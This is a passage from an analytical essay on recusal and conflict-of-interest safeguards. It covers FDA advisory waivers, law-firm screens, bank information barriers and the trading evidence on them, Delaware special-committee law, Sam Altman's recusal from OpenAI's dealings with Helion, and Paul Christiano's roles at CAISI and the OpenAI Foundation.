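CSPI analysed the same data and reached the opposite conclusion about replacements, according to its statement in Quality Digest's *FDA Could Find Independent Experts* (2007). Both sides had something to gain from their answer, since the FDA wanted to keep its freedom to grant waivers and CSPI had long campaigned against industry influence.

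In the 2006 study, seven of the 16 drug committees had conflict rates of 20% or less, while the anaesthetics committee's rate was 51%. According to GAO's recent figures, the cancer committee received 24 of the 51 waivers granted between June 2018 and September 2024, while eight of the 17 other drug committees received none. Independent experts are evidently scarce in some fields but not in others, so the FDA's difficulty in finding independent cancer specialists is a poor reason for leniency elsewhere.

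Some of the scarcity may also come from how the agency recruits. GAO found in 2008 that FDA staff considered word of mouth their most effective method. The staff also agreed that they were looking for the same leading experts whom companies wanted for research. People recommended by leading researchers will tend to know the same companies. GAO thought wider outreach might have helped.

Waivers became less common after Congress capped them in 2007, and they stayed rare after it lifted the cap in 2012. From 2015 to 2024, fewer than 4% of meeting participants received one each year. This does not settle the case for stricter rules, because the FDA was also consulting its committees much less. AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask* reports that about half of new drugs went before a committee in 2010 and only 6% in 2021. Nobody on the panel it covered was certain why. If the FDA had stopped holding the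 meetings that were hardest to staff, waivers would have fallen without any improvement in recruitment.

### Removing members altogether

In 2025, US health officials began to remove whole groups of advisers instead of managing their conflicts one meeting at a time. In April, the FDA's commissioner announced that the agency would remove industry representatives from its committees wherever the law allowed. These representatives have no vote, and they are exempt from the conflict-of-interest rules because their job is to speak for the industry. Removing them makes sense only if people without votes can influence a committee. The FDA could not remove all of them, because federal law requires a representative of drug manufacturers on committees that advise on approving new drugs.

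Two months later, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on vaccines, citing conflicts of interest among his reasons. Under that committee's partial exclusion policy, a member who ran trials for a vaccine maker could discuss its products after disclosing the tie but had to abstain from voting on them.

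Someone who distrusts partial exclusion could reasonably have asked for conflicted members to leave the room, or for the committee to stop appointing people who run company trials. Dismissing everyone went much further. It ended the influence of members with ties over future general guidance, which recusal from single votes would not have done, but it also removed members without ties. It did not ensure that the new members would have fewer conflicts, which depends on whom the secretary appoints and how carefully anyone checks them.

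Screening may also need to cover the patient and consumer representatives on FDA committees, some of whom are active in advocacy groups that drug companies help to fund. According to *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026), the FDA has paid less attention to these ties than to those of its scientists. A patient representative who owns no shares and receives no fees may still know that the group's helpline depends on a grant from the company whose drug is up for a vote.

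## Information barriers at banks and law firms

The FDA mostly trusts its advisers to declare their own ties. Law firms and banks can't rely on trust as much, because their staff hold clients' secrets that colleagues could use against those clients. Both therefore work under rules about information screens, and researchers have used banks' trading records to check whether the screens work.

### What a law firm has to do

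A law firm usually needs a screen when it hires someone from the other side. Suppose a lawyer defends a drug company against a patent claim for two years, then joins the firm that represents the claimant. She can't work on the claim, and by default neither can her new colleagues. Lawyers call this second restriction imputation, and it rests on a presumption that people in one firm share what they know.

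The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes Model Rules, which each state adopts with its own changes. Under *Rule 1.10* (2023), a firm that hires a lawyer whose work at her previous firm creates a conflict can keep the case if it screens her in time, gives her no part of the fee and promptly notifies the affected former client in writing. Rule 1.0(k) defines screening as isolating a lawyer from any participation in the matter through timely procedures that are reasonably adequate to protect the information she must keep secret. The ABA's official comment adds that she should have no access to the firm's files on the case (Spahn, 2022, *ABA Model Rules Specific Notes*).

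Denying the lawyer a share of the fee removes one reason to help her colleagues, although a partner still gains in the long run if her firm does well. The notice lets the former client check that the firm is complying, according to the copy of the rule on DefenseWiki, an online legal reference. The party with the most to lose therefore does the checking. Washington State goes further in *LLLT RPC 1.10*, its rule for legal technicians licensed to do limited legal work. The former client gets a sworn description of the screen and can ask for updates or for a court to supervise it. OGE's model letter, by contrast, goes to the employee's own colleagues.

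The ABA's screening requirements vary with the type of conflict. Downey Law Group (2011) counted up to six elements of a screen in the Model Rules, three of which always apply. Rule 1.11 covers lawyers who move between government and private practice. When a government lawyer joins a firm, the firm needs much the same screen, and the notice goes to her old agency. But the rule mainly concerns matters with specific parties, so someone who helped write a regulation can usually advise companies on it afterwards. When a private lawyer joins an agency, she must stay out of her old cases, but her new colleagues can work on them. The ABA calls a screen prudent in that situation but doesn't require one.

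Rule 1.10 is also lenient about personal interests. If a lawyer has to stay out of a case because she owns shares in the opposing company, her colleagues can normally carry on without a formal screen. They cannot if there is a significant risk that her interest will limit their work for the client. In the ABA comment's example, a lawyer owns the opposing party, and the whole firm must withdraw if her colleagues would hold back out of loyalty to her. Similar loyalty may have helped applicants in the Swedish grant competition.

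### Why some states reject screens

Supporters of screens argue that lawyers change jobs often, and that if one new arrival could disqualify a firm from a case, firms would hesitate to hire her and clients would lose lawyers they had chosen. They want firms to be able to rebut the presumption that a new lawyer shares a former client's secrets with her colleagues. Several California rules let a screen do this without the former client's consent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California Lawyers Association Ethics Committee Issues Formal Opinion on Ethical Screens* (2021). Critics object that the former client must trust its opponents to enforce the screen. It can read the firm's letter about the screen, but it can't see whether the lawyer discusses the case with her colleagues.

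States differ on whether screening a conflicted lawyer lets the rest of the firm take the case. New Hampshire Judicial Branch's *Rule 1.10. Imputation of Conflicts of Interest* makes an exception to its general ban for personal interests but not for screened lawyers. Colorado considered the question in 2006 and 2007 and allowed screens in narrow circumstances. *Private Screening* notes that several states had already done so against the ABA's position at the time. California's bar rejected a screening rule in 2010 and left the question to be decided case by case, according to Hinshaw's *California Bar Recommends Adoption of a Conflicts Imputation Rule* (2010).

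Several states accept a screen only if the lawyer knew little about the earlier matter or did little work on it. A later text from the State Bar of California requires that she did not substantially participate in the matter. The Massachusetts *Supreme Judicial Court Rules* allow a lawyer with material information to be screened only if neither her involvement nor her information would substantially benefit the new firm's client. A rule published by the North Dakota Courts requires that any confidential information she received be unlikely to matter much. Even if a firm has followed its state's ethics rules, a judge may demand more before letting it stay on the case.

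These states are least willing to accept a screen when the screened person knows the most. An agency that applied the Massachusetts test to a recused adviser would have to reject a screen for the expert it most wanted to keep.

According to a summary of Opinion 18-02 in the Illinois State Bar Association's *Read Illinois Rule of Professional Conduct 1.10 Imputation of Conflicts of Interest*, a firm can screen a lawyer who is joining but can't use screens to insulate existing members from each other's conflicts. Most recused advisers are existing members, who have worked with the decision-makers for years and will keep working with them after the case is over.

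### The wall inside a bank

A company that wants a loan may have to tell its bank about falling sales or a planned takeover before its shareholders know. A trader at the same bank could profit from this information, and an analyst who publishes research could pass it on to favoured customers. Banks therefore separate the "private side", which holds clients' secrets, from the "public side", which trades and publishes. Bankers call the barrier between them a Chinese wall, an ethical wall or an information barrier.

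*China Walls* (Lee, Nathan and Wang, 2024) describes a typical information barrier as having separate entrances, opaque and soundproof partitions, and recorded communications. Access logs show who opened a file. A restricted list names companies whose shares staff may not trade or recommend. Since a new name on that list hints that something is happening, compliance officers also keep a confidential watch list and compare it with the bank's trades. If the private side needs an analyst's opinion on a deal, a compliance officer approves the contact and records it. The analyst must then follow the private side's restrictions until the news is public.

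A wall protects the bank as well as its clients. A staff report from the SEC, the US markets regulator, describes walls as both a safeguard against insider trading and a defence for firms accused of it. In the European Union, a bank may trade a borrower's shares while its loan officers hold confidential information about the borrower, as long as the wall keeps that information from the traders. Tuch (2014), in *Financial Conglomerates and Chinese Walls*, adds that a wall lets a bank meet duties to clients that would otherwise conflict, such as keeping one client's secret while advising another who would want to know it.

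Tuch objects that walls keep this legal effect even though they fail in important contexts. Norman Poser had made a similar argument in *Chinese Wall or Emperor's New Clothes?* He accepted that walls are sometimes useful but called the wall at some firms a "convenient fiction" for avoiding liability.

### German banks and their borrowers

The best evidence of leaks comes from Germany, where banks may still trade for their own profit in the shares of companies they lend to. *Know Your Customer* (Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber, 2026) combines the central bank's register of loans with the market regulator's record of trades from 2012 to 2017. It covers 47 banks, 618 listed companies and 39,994 pieces of company news. In the study, a bank counts as a company's main lender if it was the largest lender or had made at least a quarter of the company's loans.

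They then looked at what each bank bought and sold in the two weeks before the news. They compared the main lender's trades with other banks' trades ahead of the same announcement, and with its own trades in companies from the same industry where it was not a main lender.

Main lenders bought more before good news. The difference was small for news in general but almost seven times as large for unscheduled announcements, such as profit warnings and special dividends. Before good news of this kind, a main lender's extra purchases averaged 0.002% of the company's shares, worth about €44,000 at a company of average size in the sample. Main lenders also sold more before bad news, though the effect was about a third as large. These averages include the many cases in which a bank didn't trade.

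Haselmann and colleagues also counted how often a bank traded in the right direction before unscheduled news that moved a company's share price by more than 2%, and reversed the trade afterwards. Random trading would do this 25% of the time. Banks that were not the company's main lender did it 25.8% of the time, and the rate was 6.2 percentage points higher for main lenders.

A bank earned roughly €400,000 more per quarter from trading the shares of each company to which it was the main lender than from trading another company's shares, which made about nothing on average. These banks were the main lender to 11 companies on average. When the researchers compared a bank's profits from trading the same company's shares during and outside the lending relationship, the estimate doubled to about €800,000, with more statistical uncertainty.

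### Whether the banks were just better analysts

If a bank lends to a carmaker, its traders may do well simply because the bank understands carmakers, even if they hear nothing from the loan officers. Haselmann and colleagues first addressed this possibility by looking at unscheduled news. Expertise should help most with scheduled earnings reports, but the lenders' advantage was larger when the news was a surprise.

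The lenders' advantage appeared only during the lending relationship, with no significant effect before or after, whereas a bank's knowledge of a company should build up before the loan and fade slowly after it ends. The advantage was also about three times as large in the quarter after a new loan, when the borrower would recently have had to give the bank new information.

The third test used announcements involving two companies, such as a merger between a bank's borrower and a company that did not borrow from the bank. The bank's chance of a well-timed trade in the second company's shares rose by about 20 percentage points before the joint news, but the bank had no detectable advantage before other news about that company.

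This last result is the hardest to explain by skill, although there were relatively few such announcements. An analyst relying on skill would have to guess which company the borrower was about to buy. Skill could explain the timing if the bank assigns a good analyst to a company only while lending to it.

Nobody observed information crossing the wall, so its route is uncertain. A loan officer may have talked to a trader. Haselmann and colleagues suggest it may also have passed through the bank's risk managers, who see both sides of the wall because banking rules require them to assess the combined risk from lending and trading. Suppose the traders have bet against a borrower that is about to announce good news. A risk manager who knows about the news may order them to reduce the bet, and they can infer something from the order even if nobody mentions the news. The main lenders did tend to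 close bets against borrowers before good news and to sell existing holdings before bad news, but direct leaks could produce the same pattern.

Some of the trading looks deliberate. Banks built their well-timed positions in borrowers' shares from many small trades, and a bank's trading habits changed when its lending relationship with a company began or ended. The lenders also had no advantage before news that moved the price by more than 10%. Nearly all the prosecutions the German regulator disclosed involved price moves that large, so the lenders may have avoided trades likely to attract attention, or the news may have surprised them too. Other traders gave the lenders worse prices in private deals, where they could see who they were trading with, which suggests they were suspicious.

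American evidence supports the same conclusion. *Eliminating Conflicts of Interests in Banks* (Avci, Schipani and Seyhun, 2018) found that banks and other advisers earned returns more than 25% above the market when they traded in the shares of companies they were advising. This shows how valuable a client's information can be. But the study covers only trades that advisers reported to the regulator, as they were required to do, so it is weaker evidence than the German results that information crosses the barriers.

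### A wall that seems to hold

Most earlier studies also found leaks. Lee and colleagues list eight that did, including Seyhun (2008), and one exception, Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu (2012). That study examined investment banks advising on takeovers and other deals, and found little sign that the banks' trading desks or customers had traded on confidential information about the deals.

Lee and colleagues then found a second exception when they studied 20 million currency trades involving the Israeli shekel between January 2019 and March 2024. Some international banking groups own both a currency dealer and investment funds. An information barrier separates the dealer from the funds, but not the funds from each other. If information crossed the barrier, an exceptionally large trade by the dealer should have prompted extra trading by the group's own funds.

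Dealers did not detectably pass information about large trades to funds in their own group. Those funds traded no more than unrelated funds did on the day of a large trade. Funds outside the group that often dealt with the same dealer raised their trading by 0.76 standard deviations that day, even though the researchers left out any that traded with the dealer that day or later. But when the large trade came from one of the group's own funds, its sister funds increased their trading by at least 1.8 standard deviations. Companies in the same group were evidently keen to share information when no barrier separated them.

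These figures come from a December 2024 draft. The test for leaks from dealers to funds could have missed a rise of up to 0.53 standard deviations in the funds' trading, more than two-thirds of the response among the dealer's regular customers. The test for leaks from funds to dealers was more precise and also found no leaks.

The German and Israeli results may be compatible. Lee and colleagues suggest that regulation was still tightening during the German study, and say that US regulators now fine groups for a weak wall even without proof that anyone misused confidential information. The settings also differed. In Germany, the loan officers and traders often worked for the same bank under one risk department, and a lender might know about a takeover weeks ahead. In Israel, the dealers and funds were separate companies that virtually never traded with each other, and currency information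 loses its value within days.

### Stopping facts and stopping opinions

Walls and screens mainly keep facts from people who have a motive to use them. At a bank, those people are the traders, and at a law firm, they are the screened lawyer's new colleagues, who want to win against her former client. A recused adviser, by contrast, has the motive himself and influences others by giving them opinions, such as "a 15% limit is too strict".

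Shared opinions are harder to trace than leaked facts. When a company announces a takeover, its share price moves, and researchers can check who bought shares beforehand. They will have no such announcement to show them that 20% was the wrong limit or that the adviser was the reason for it. To repeat the German tests, they would need many decisions from before, during and after his conflict, some affecting his company and some not, but an agency may set a hazard limit only once in several years.

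A loan officer who tips off a trader knows he is breaking a rule, but a colleague who repeats the adviser's argument about the limit is doing her job, and the argument may be correct.

A restricted list would be hard to write for an adviser's opinions. A list that named only his company would still let him discuss the hazard limit, and one that covered every subject that might affect the company would leave him little to advise on.

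US rules bar investment bankers from supervising their bank's research analysts or setting the analysts' pay, because bankers used to press analysts to praise companies whose business the bankers wanted. An agency could similarly give a conflicted adviser no say over the careers of the people who write the agency's tests.

Supervised crossings would be easier to copy. If an official recorded what the adviser recommended about the limit, and when, a later reviewer could at least compare his advice with the result. The record wouldn't show whether he was biased or include anything he said at a conference.

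The suspected leak through risk managers resembles an adviser's influence more closely than a direct tip does. A risk manager can change what traders do by lowering their trading limits, without telling them anything about a borrower. Similarly, an adviser who helps choose which hazards an agency tests first can affect a company's chances without mentioning the company.

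## Company directors who step aside

An agency's adviser can usually influence colleagues only by persuading them, but someone with a conflict of interest in a company may also be able to dismiss them. A shareholder with most of the votes can replace the directors, and a chief executive can decide which of his staff get promoted. Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, has detailed rules about who may decide for a company when someone with that much power stands to gain from a deal. Those rules can be used to judge Sam Altman's recusal, as chief executive of OpenAI, from its dealings with Helion Energy, a nuclear fusion company of which he owns about a third.

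### Abstaining from the vote

Delaware judges review most board decisions under the business judgment rule, which presumes that the directors were loyal to the company. They normally apply a much harder test, called entire fairness, when a controlling shareholder is on both sides of a deal. Under this test, which the Delaware Supreme Court sets out in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026), the defendants must show that both the price and the process were fair. Judges often can't dismiss such a case early, so the company may face an expensive lawsuit even if the deal was a good one.

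In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), Signal owned just over half of UOP and wanted to buy the rest. Two UOP directors who also worked for Signal used UOP's information to write a study for Signal, which found that any price up to $24 a share would be a good investment. UOP's outside directors never saw the study and approved $21. Signal's people on the UOP board took part in the meeting but abstained from the vote. The difference of $3 a share was worth about $17 million to the minority shareholders.

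The directors' abstentions didn't save the deal, because the study had already given Signal an advantage. The court wrote that the result could have been entirely different if UOP had appointed a committee of outside directors to bargain with Signal. It also allowed directors with two loyalties to step aside, but only if they took no part in the matter at all.

### What a special committee needs

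A special committee is a group of directors with no stake in a deal who take it over from the rest of the board. It needs real power to refuse the deal, which the committee in *Kahn v. Lynch* (1994) lacked. Alcatel owned 43% of Lynch Communication, and one of Alcatel's directors had told the independent directors that they had to do what a 43% owner told them. Alcatel later offered to buy the rest of the company. When the committee held out for more money, Alcatel threatened to take a lower offer straight to the shareholders, and the committee gave in. The court held that the committee had not worked properly, and that even one that had would only have shifted the burden of proof to the person suing.

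*Kahn v. M&F Worldwide* (2014), usually called MFW, gave companies a way to avoid the entire-fairness test. Ronald Perelman's holding company owned 43% of M&F Worldwide and bought the rest after a special committee negotiated the price up from $24 to $25 a share. The court applied the business judgment rule because Perelman's company had agreed at the outset not to proceed without approval from both the committee and a majority of the other shareholders. The committee also had to be independent, free to choose its own advisers, able to reject the deal for good, and careful in negotiating the price. The shareholders had to be well informed and not coerced.

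These conditions guard against influence that comes before the vote. A committee that uses the company's regular bankers and lawyers is taking advice from people who hope to keep the controlling shareholder's business. A committee that can negotiate but not refuse will end up with whatever the other side is willing to pay. If the buyer could delay accepting the two conditions, he could later offer a shareholder vote instead of a higher price.

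In *Olenik v. Lodzinski* (2019), the court enforced the requirement that the MFW conditions be in place "at the outset". According to the complaint, an energy company's managers and its alleged controlling shareholder had discussed a merger for months, and had valued the two companies together, before anyone imposed the conditions. They had not agreed a price, but the court thought the valuations had set the range for later bargaining, and refused to dismiss the case. The experiment in which judges awarded more damages after hearing a high settlement demand suggests that the court was right to worry about early numbers.

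In 2024 *In re Match Group* made the MFW route stricter. IAC, which controlled the dating company Match, had separated the two businesses with the approval of a three-member committee and the minority shareholders. One committee member had been IAC's finance chief. The court ruled that all of MFW's conditions apply whenever a controlling shareholder is on both sides of a deal and gets a benefit that other shareholders don't, not just in buyouts. It also required every committee member to be independent. That requirement makes sense because, as Justice Kennedy reasoned in Castille's case, a conflicted member may sway the others before anyone votes.

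### What became easier in 2025

The *Match* decision worried companies, according to Klehr's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026). In March 2025 Delaware's legislature responded with Senate Bill 21, which passed the senate 20–0 and the house 32–7.

| Situation | After *Match* (2024) | After Senate Bill 21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Only a committee or only the other shareholders approve a controlling shareholder's ordinary deal | Entire fairness applies, but the person suing must prove unfairness | Nobody can win damages or other relief for breach of fiduciary duty |
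| A controlling shareholder buys out the others | Lenient review requires both approvals | Protection still requires both approvals |
| A court decides that one committee member had a conflict | The committee doesn't count as independent | The committee still counts if most of its disinterested members approved |
| A shareholder with less than a third of the votes dominates the company | Can count as a controlling shareholder | Normally doesn't count |

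Under the bill, courts also presume that a public company's directors are disinterested if the board has found them independent under stock exchange rules, though a plaintiff can try to rebut the presumption.

The committee must still have the power to reject the deal and to negotiate it or oversee the negotiation. For ordinary deals, however, the new text doesn't mention separate advisers or require the committee to exist before anyone discusses terms. A committee formed after both sides had settled everything could hardly claim to have had the power to negotiate, but one formed after an early valuation like the one in *Olenik* probably could.

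Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder in Clearway Energy, challenged the bill within weeks. Clearway had bought an asset connected with an Idaho wind project from its majority shareholder. The price rose from $107 million to $117 million. A committee approved the purchase, but the minority shareholders had no vote. Rutledge alleged that Clearway had overpaid, and argued that the bill unconstitutionally reduced the powers of the Court of Chancery, which hears such cases.

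On 27 February 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the bill. It reasoned that the Court of Chancery still hears these claims and decides whether a company has met the new conditions. The judges only had to decide whether the legislature was allowed to make the change, so the ruling doesn't settle whether Clearway paid too much or show that one approval protects minority shareholders as well as two.

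Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026) notes that Senate Bill 21 also covers deals in which a director or officer has an interest. Such a deal falls within the safe harbor if the disinterested directors know the material facts, including any part the director or officer played in starting or negotiating it, and most of them approve. Altman would fall into this category because he owns no direct share of OpenAI and so isn't its controlling shareholder. Delaware law would not normally have required OpenAI to meet all the MFW conditions for a deal with Helion. They are still a good standard for judging one, because a chief executive can have as much power over the people deciding as a large shareholder does.

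### Altman's stake in Helion

Altman testified about his stake in Helion in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against him and OpenAI. GeekWire reported that Altman owned roughly a third of the company, a stake worth about $1.65 billion in late 2025. He had invested $375 million in 2021 and chaired Helion's board from 2015 until March 2026.

At OpenAI, by contrast, Altman earned a salary of $66,000 in 2024 and held no direct equity, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026). Most chief executives would lose money on their own shares if their company overpaid a supplier. If OpenAI overpaid Helion by $90 million, his Helion stake might gain about $30 million in value, and he would have no OpenAI shares to lose value.

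OpenAI and Helion made their first agreement in 2024. Altman testified that it gave OpenAI an opportunity to buy power in the future, and that OpenAI had not yet bought any. He knew of a second agreement, made in March 2026, but said he wasn't familiar with its details. That month, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the companies were in advanced talks to guarantee OpenAI 12.5% of Helion's output. OpenAI would get 5 gigawatts by 2030 and 50 gigawatts by 2035, although nobody has yet built a commercially viable fusion plant.

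An agreement like this can be valuable to Helion before the company produces any electricity. Helion cited the contract to investors while raising money, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted in Mint as *Sam Altman's side hustles blur the line*. The Journal's unnamed sources also said that Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion, at a valuation of about $35 billion. If he still owned a third of Helion before the investment, his stake would have been worth more than $11 billion on paper.

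OpenAI turned the investment down. Staff who considered it doubted Helion's technology would work, and some avoided the Slack channel set up to discuss it because they feared their messages might end up in court.

### What the recusal covered

Altman has described his recusal in different ways. When he left Helion's board in March 2026, he wrote that he would "still be recused from negotiations" because of his financial interest, according to Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Steps Down from Helion Energy Board*. When Musk's lawyer later asked him at the trial what recusal had meant in practice, he said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", GeekWire reported. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live, reported him saying that he stays out of transactions with companies in which he has an interest and lets their boards decide.

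The answer to Musk's lawyer is by far the narrowest of these. It would have let Altman suggest a deal, explain why OpenAI needed fusion power and advise the negotiators, as long as someone else made the final decision. If the Journal's sources are right, proposing the $500 million investment was consistent with that kind of recusal but not with a US federal recusal, which also covers recommendations.

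Altman may have meant different periods. His statement that he didn't know the details of the March 2026 agreement supports his claim to have stayed out of that negotiation, and a source told Axios that he had recused himself from the discussions. Bret Taylor, chair of OpenAI's board, testified that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his other companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Infinity Compliance reposted as *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*. Disclosure to the board is important, but it doesn't show who took over from him.

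Neither GeekWire's account of the testimony nor the Journal's investigation names the person who negotiated for OpenAI or establishes whether independent directors took charge before the two sides discussed terms. After Altman's brief removal in 2023, OpenAI's board strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and created an audit committee to review conflicts, but it never published the details.

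On 8 May 2026, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman asking for the policy, all documents about the audit committee and a briefing from a senior OpenAI lawyer (House Oversight Committee, 2026). He gave OpenAI until 22 May. Comer expressed concern that Altman may have used OpenAI to increase the value of his other companies, but his information about Helion came from the Journal, so the letter doesn't independently confirm the story. Neither side appears to have published an answer.

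Musk's complaint accused Altman of self-dealing through Helion and other companies. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and that the judge adopted its verdict. According to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*, Musk lost because he had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether the Helion deals were self-dealing. OpenAI has filed draft documents for a share offering, but its detailed disclosures are confidential for now.

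### Deciding in the chief executive's place

Employees who decide in place of a recused chief executive still work for him afterwards. Suppose one of them believes that a deal with his other company would cost her employer $50 million. If she owns 0.01% of her employer, stopping the deal saves her $5,000. If opposing it carries even a 2% chance of losing a promotion worth $1 million to her, her expected loss is $20,000. On money alone, she is better off keeping quiet. A director on a special committee doesn't need the chief executive's approval for a promotion, and she has a legal duty to refuse a bad deal.

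People care about more than money, and the numbers above are invented. OpenAI refused to invest $500 million in Helion even though Altman himself had proposed it, which is good evidence that his colleagues could resist him. But that sum was large and the technology doubtful. An agreement to buy electricity that may never exist is easier to approve, because OpenAI might not have to pay much for years.

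After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023, nearly 670 of the company's roughly 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless he returned and the board resigned, according to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025). Mira Murati, whom the board had just appointed interim chief executive, also signed. The employees may have acted out of loyalty, concern for the company or worry about the value of their own shares. Whatever their reasons, a director who later had to refuse Altman something would remember that most of the directors who dismissed him lost their seats.

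Even the most senior substitutes may not be disinterested. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, holds stakes in two startups that Altman backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund, according to the House Oversight Committee, which cites evidence from the Musk trial. There is no sign that Brockman handled the Helion talks. But if he had voted on them as a director, someone could have argued that he had a material relationship with Altman and so was not disinterested under Delaware law.

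A committee considering Helion would also have needed its own experts. Helion doesn't publish its research and closely guards access to its technology, so outside specialists find its progress hard to judge. After a decade as chairman, Altman probably knew more about the company than anyone else at OpenAI. OpenAI's decision-makers therefore depended on people with a stake in Helion for the facts. They could have reduced that dependence by making access for OpenAI's own engineers a condition of any agreement. Microsoft's separate decision to buy power from Helion offers some reassurance, since Microsoft's executives don't work for Altman, but Microsoft is also one of OpenAI's largest investors.

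The requirement that a committee start early is the hardest to apply to a chief executive. Altman testified that he spent "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power, and he did some of that work while he chaired Helion. If he decides that OpenAI needs tens of gigawatts, every energy company with an ambitious plan becomes more attractive, including his own. That decision is general guidance, and it may well be right. A special committee could refuse Helion's terms, but it could not run OpenAI's energy strategy without taking over much of Altman's job.

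Recusal at OpenAI also doesn't cover what Altman asks of OpenAI's investors. The Journal reported, citing one person familiar with the discussions, that he asked SoftBank to invest in Helion while SoftBank was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the Helion deal himself, which surprised some of his staff. Son may have liked Helion, but he also had a reason to please Altman, and nobody at OpenAI had to approve the request or the deal.

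In one other case, Altman helped OpenAI negotiate a $200 million data deal with Reddit even though he held a significant stake in Reddit. He testified that the deal came out of mediation, under threat of legal action, and that OpenAI's board had asked him to take part because he had the most context. That is the usual argument for letting a conflicted expert speak, but a negotiator does more than answer questions. The board could have asked him to brief an independent negotiator and then leave.

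Independent directors could have taken charge of the Helion deal as soon as anyone suggested it, and recorded Altman's suggestion. The staff who negotiated could have reported to those directors on this deal, and the directors could have set their bonuses for the year. OpenAI has some practice running a board committee without its chief executive, since Altman left the safety committee in 2024. This arrangement would have been easy for one contract, but it becomes harder to sustain as contracts multiply. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) also lists the payments company Stripe and the chipmaker Cerebras among the companies that deal with OpenAI and in which Altman has a stake.

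The OECD recommends changing someone's duties when a conflict keeps coming back, but securing energy and computing power is a large part of Altman's job. He could sell his shares instead, but a buyer for a third of a private fusion company would probably be hard to find, and the price might depend on whether OpenAI had promised to buy that company's electricity.

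## Paul Christiano, government adviser and OpenAI board member

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed the researcher Paul Christiano to its board and to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The foundation described him as a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department office that tests new AI models. Christiano has written that he owns no OpenAI equity. Altman stood to make money from Helion, but Christiano's conflict comes from owing duties to two organisations, one of which tests the other's products.

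Christiano has a vote on the Foundation's board but is only a non-voting observer on the company's, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining both boards. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, is also a non-voting observer at the company. Under OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, Kolter may attend every company board meeting and see what the board learns about AI safety decisions, Fortune (2025) reported. The Foundation didn't say whether Christiano has the same access, but any observer at those meetings is likely to hear plans that outsiders don't.

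### From OpenAI to the government and back

From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model to give the kinds of answers people prefer. He then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. ARC's project for testing AI models became a separate organisation, METR. METR's page *Paul Christiano* lists him as a former adviser and board member who is no longer affiliated with it.

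Christiano joined the leadership of the US AI Safety Institute (later CAISI) in April 2024 (SiliconANGLE, 2024). On his homepage the following month, he called himself its head of AI safety. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reports that when he entered government, he left the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. In 2026 he took a similar oversight role at OpenAI without first resigning as a government adviser. He may have thought that an adviser could recuse himself more easily than the head of AI safety could, but he doesn't seem to have explained publicly why he handled the two situations differently.

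Reports differ on whether Christiano had left CAISI by then. Axios used the past tense, writing that he "served" there. Financial News wrote that he had left CAISI but still advised a government safety office in the Commerce Department, which is confusing because CAISI is itself such an office. The Foundation used the present tense and promised that he would recuse himself as an adviser, which would have been pointless if he had already left. Two days later Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, also called him a current adviser to the US government.

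His biography at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, may explain the confusion. In June 2026 the biography, *Paul Christiano*, described him as an adviser at CAISI who had previously run ARC. By August it listed him as both an adviser at CAISI and ARC's executive director. Some reporters may have assumed he left the government when he returned to ARC, or when he stopped being head of AI safety. He was most likely still an adviser when he joined OpenAI's board.

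It is less clear whether he stayed through the autumn. On 16 November Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, introduced him as the head of ARC and described his government work in the past tense. But Patel was referring to Christiano's old job as head of AI safety, which he had given up by June, so the introduction is weak evidence of whether he was still an adviser. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, a Romanian report on a talk he gave in Toronto that month, lists his posts at ARC and the Foundation but not CAISI. Neither source mentions a resignation, and nobody appears to have announced one. If he has left, he has no government work to recuse himself from, but he still knows what he learned there.

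### What the recusal covers

In a footnote to its announcement, the Foundation promised that Christiano would recuse himself from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". Including all model evaluations makes this stricter than an ordinary recusal, because it also keeps him out of tests of Anthropic's or Google's models. That is sensible because a bad result for a rival could help OpenAI. It should also mean that fewer new confidential results reach him.

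"Model evaluations" could mean only testing particular models, or it could also include designing the tests. The difference matters a great deal at an office whose main job is testing. According to the Foundation, Christiano's government work included evaluating models and finding ways to reduce the risks they pose. Under the narrow reading, he could no longer help test a model for its ability to assist a cyberattack, but he could still help write the test or set its pass mark. The broad reading would rule out those tasks too, though he could still advise on which safeguards developers should use.

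The Foundation didn't mention standards, risk thresholds, research priorities, hiring or an information screen, and it didn't name anyone who would take over Christiano's work. He may have agreed to stricter terms with the government privately, as Griles did in his ethics agreement. But the Foundation speaks for OpenAI's side of the arrangement. The Commerce Department would have to enforce it, and neither the department nor CAISI appears to have published a statement about it. On 10 September, 凤凰网's *OpenAI新任董事会高官* (2026) reported that the US government had not formally responded to the possible conflict, though this Chinese article wrongly calls Christiano the head of CAISI.

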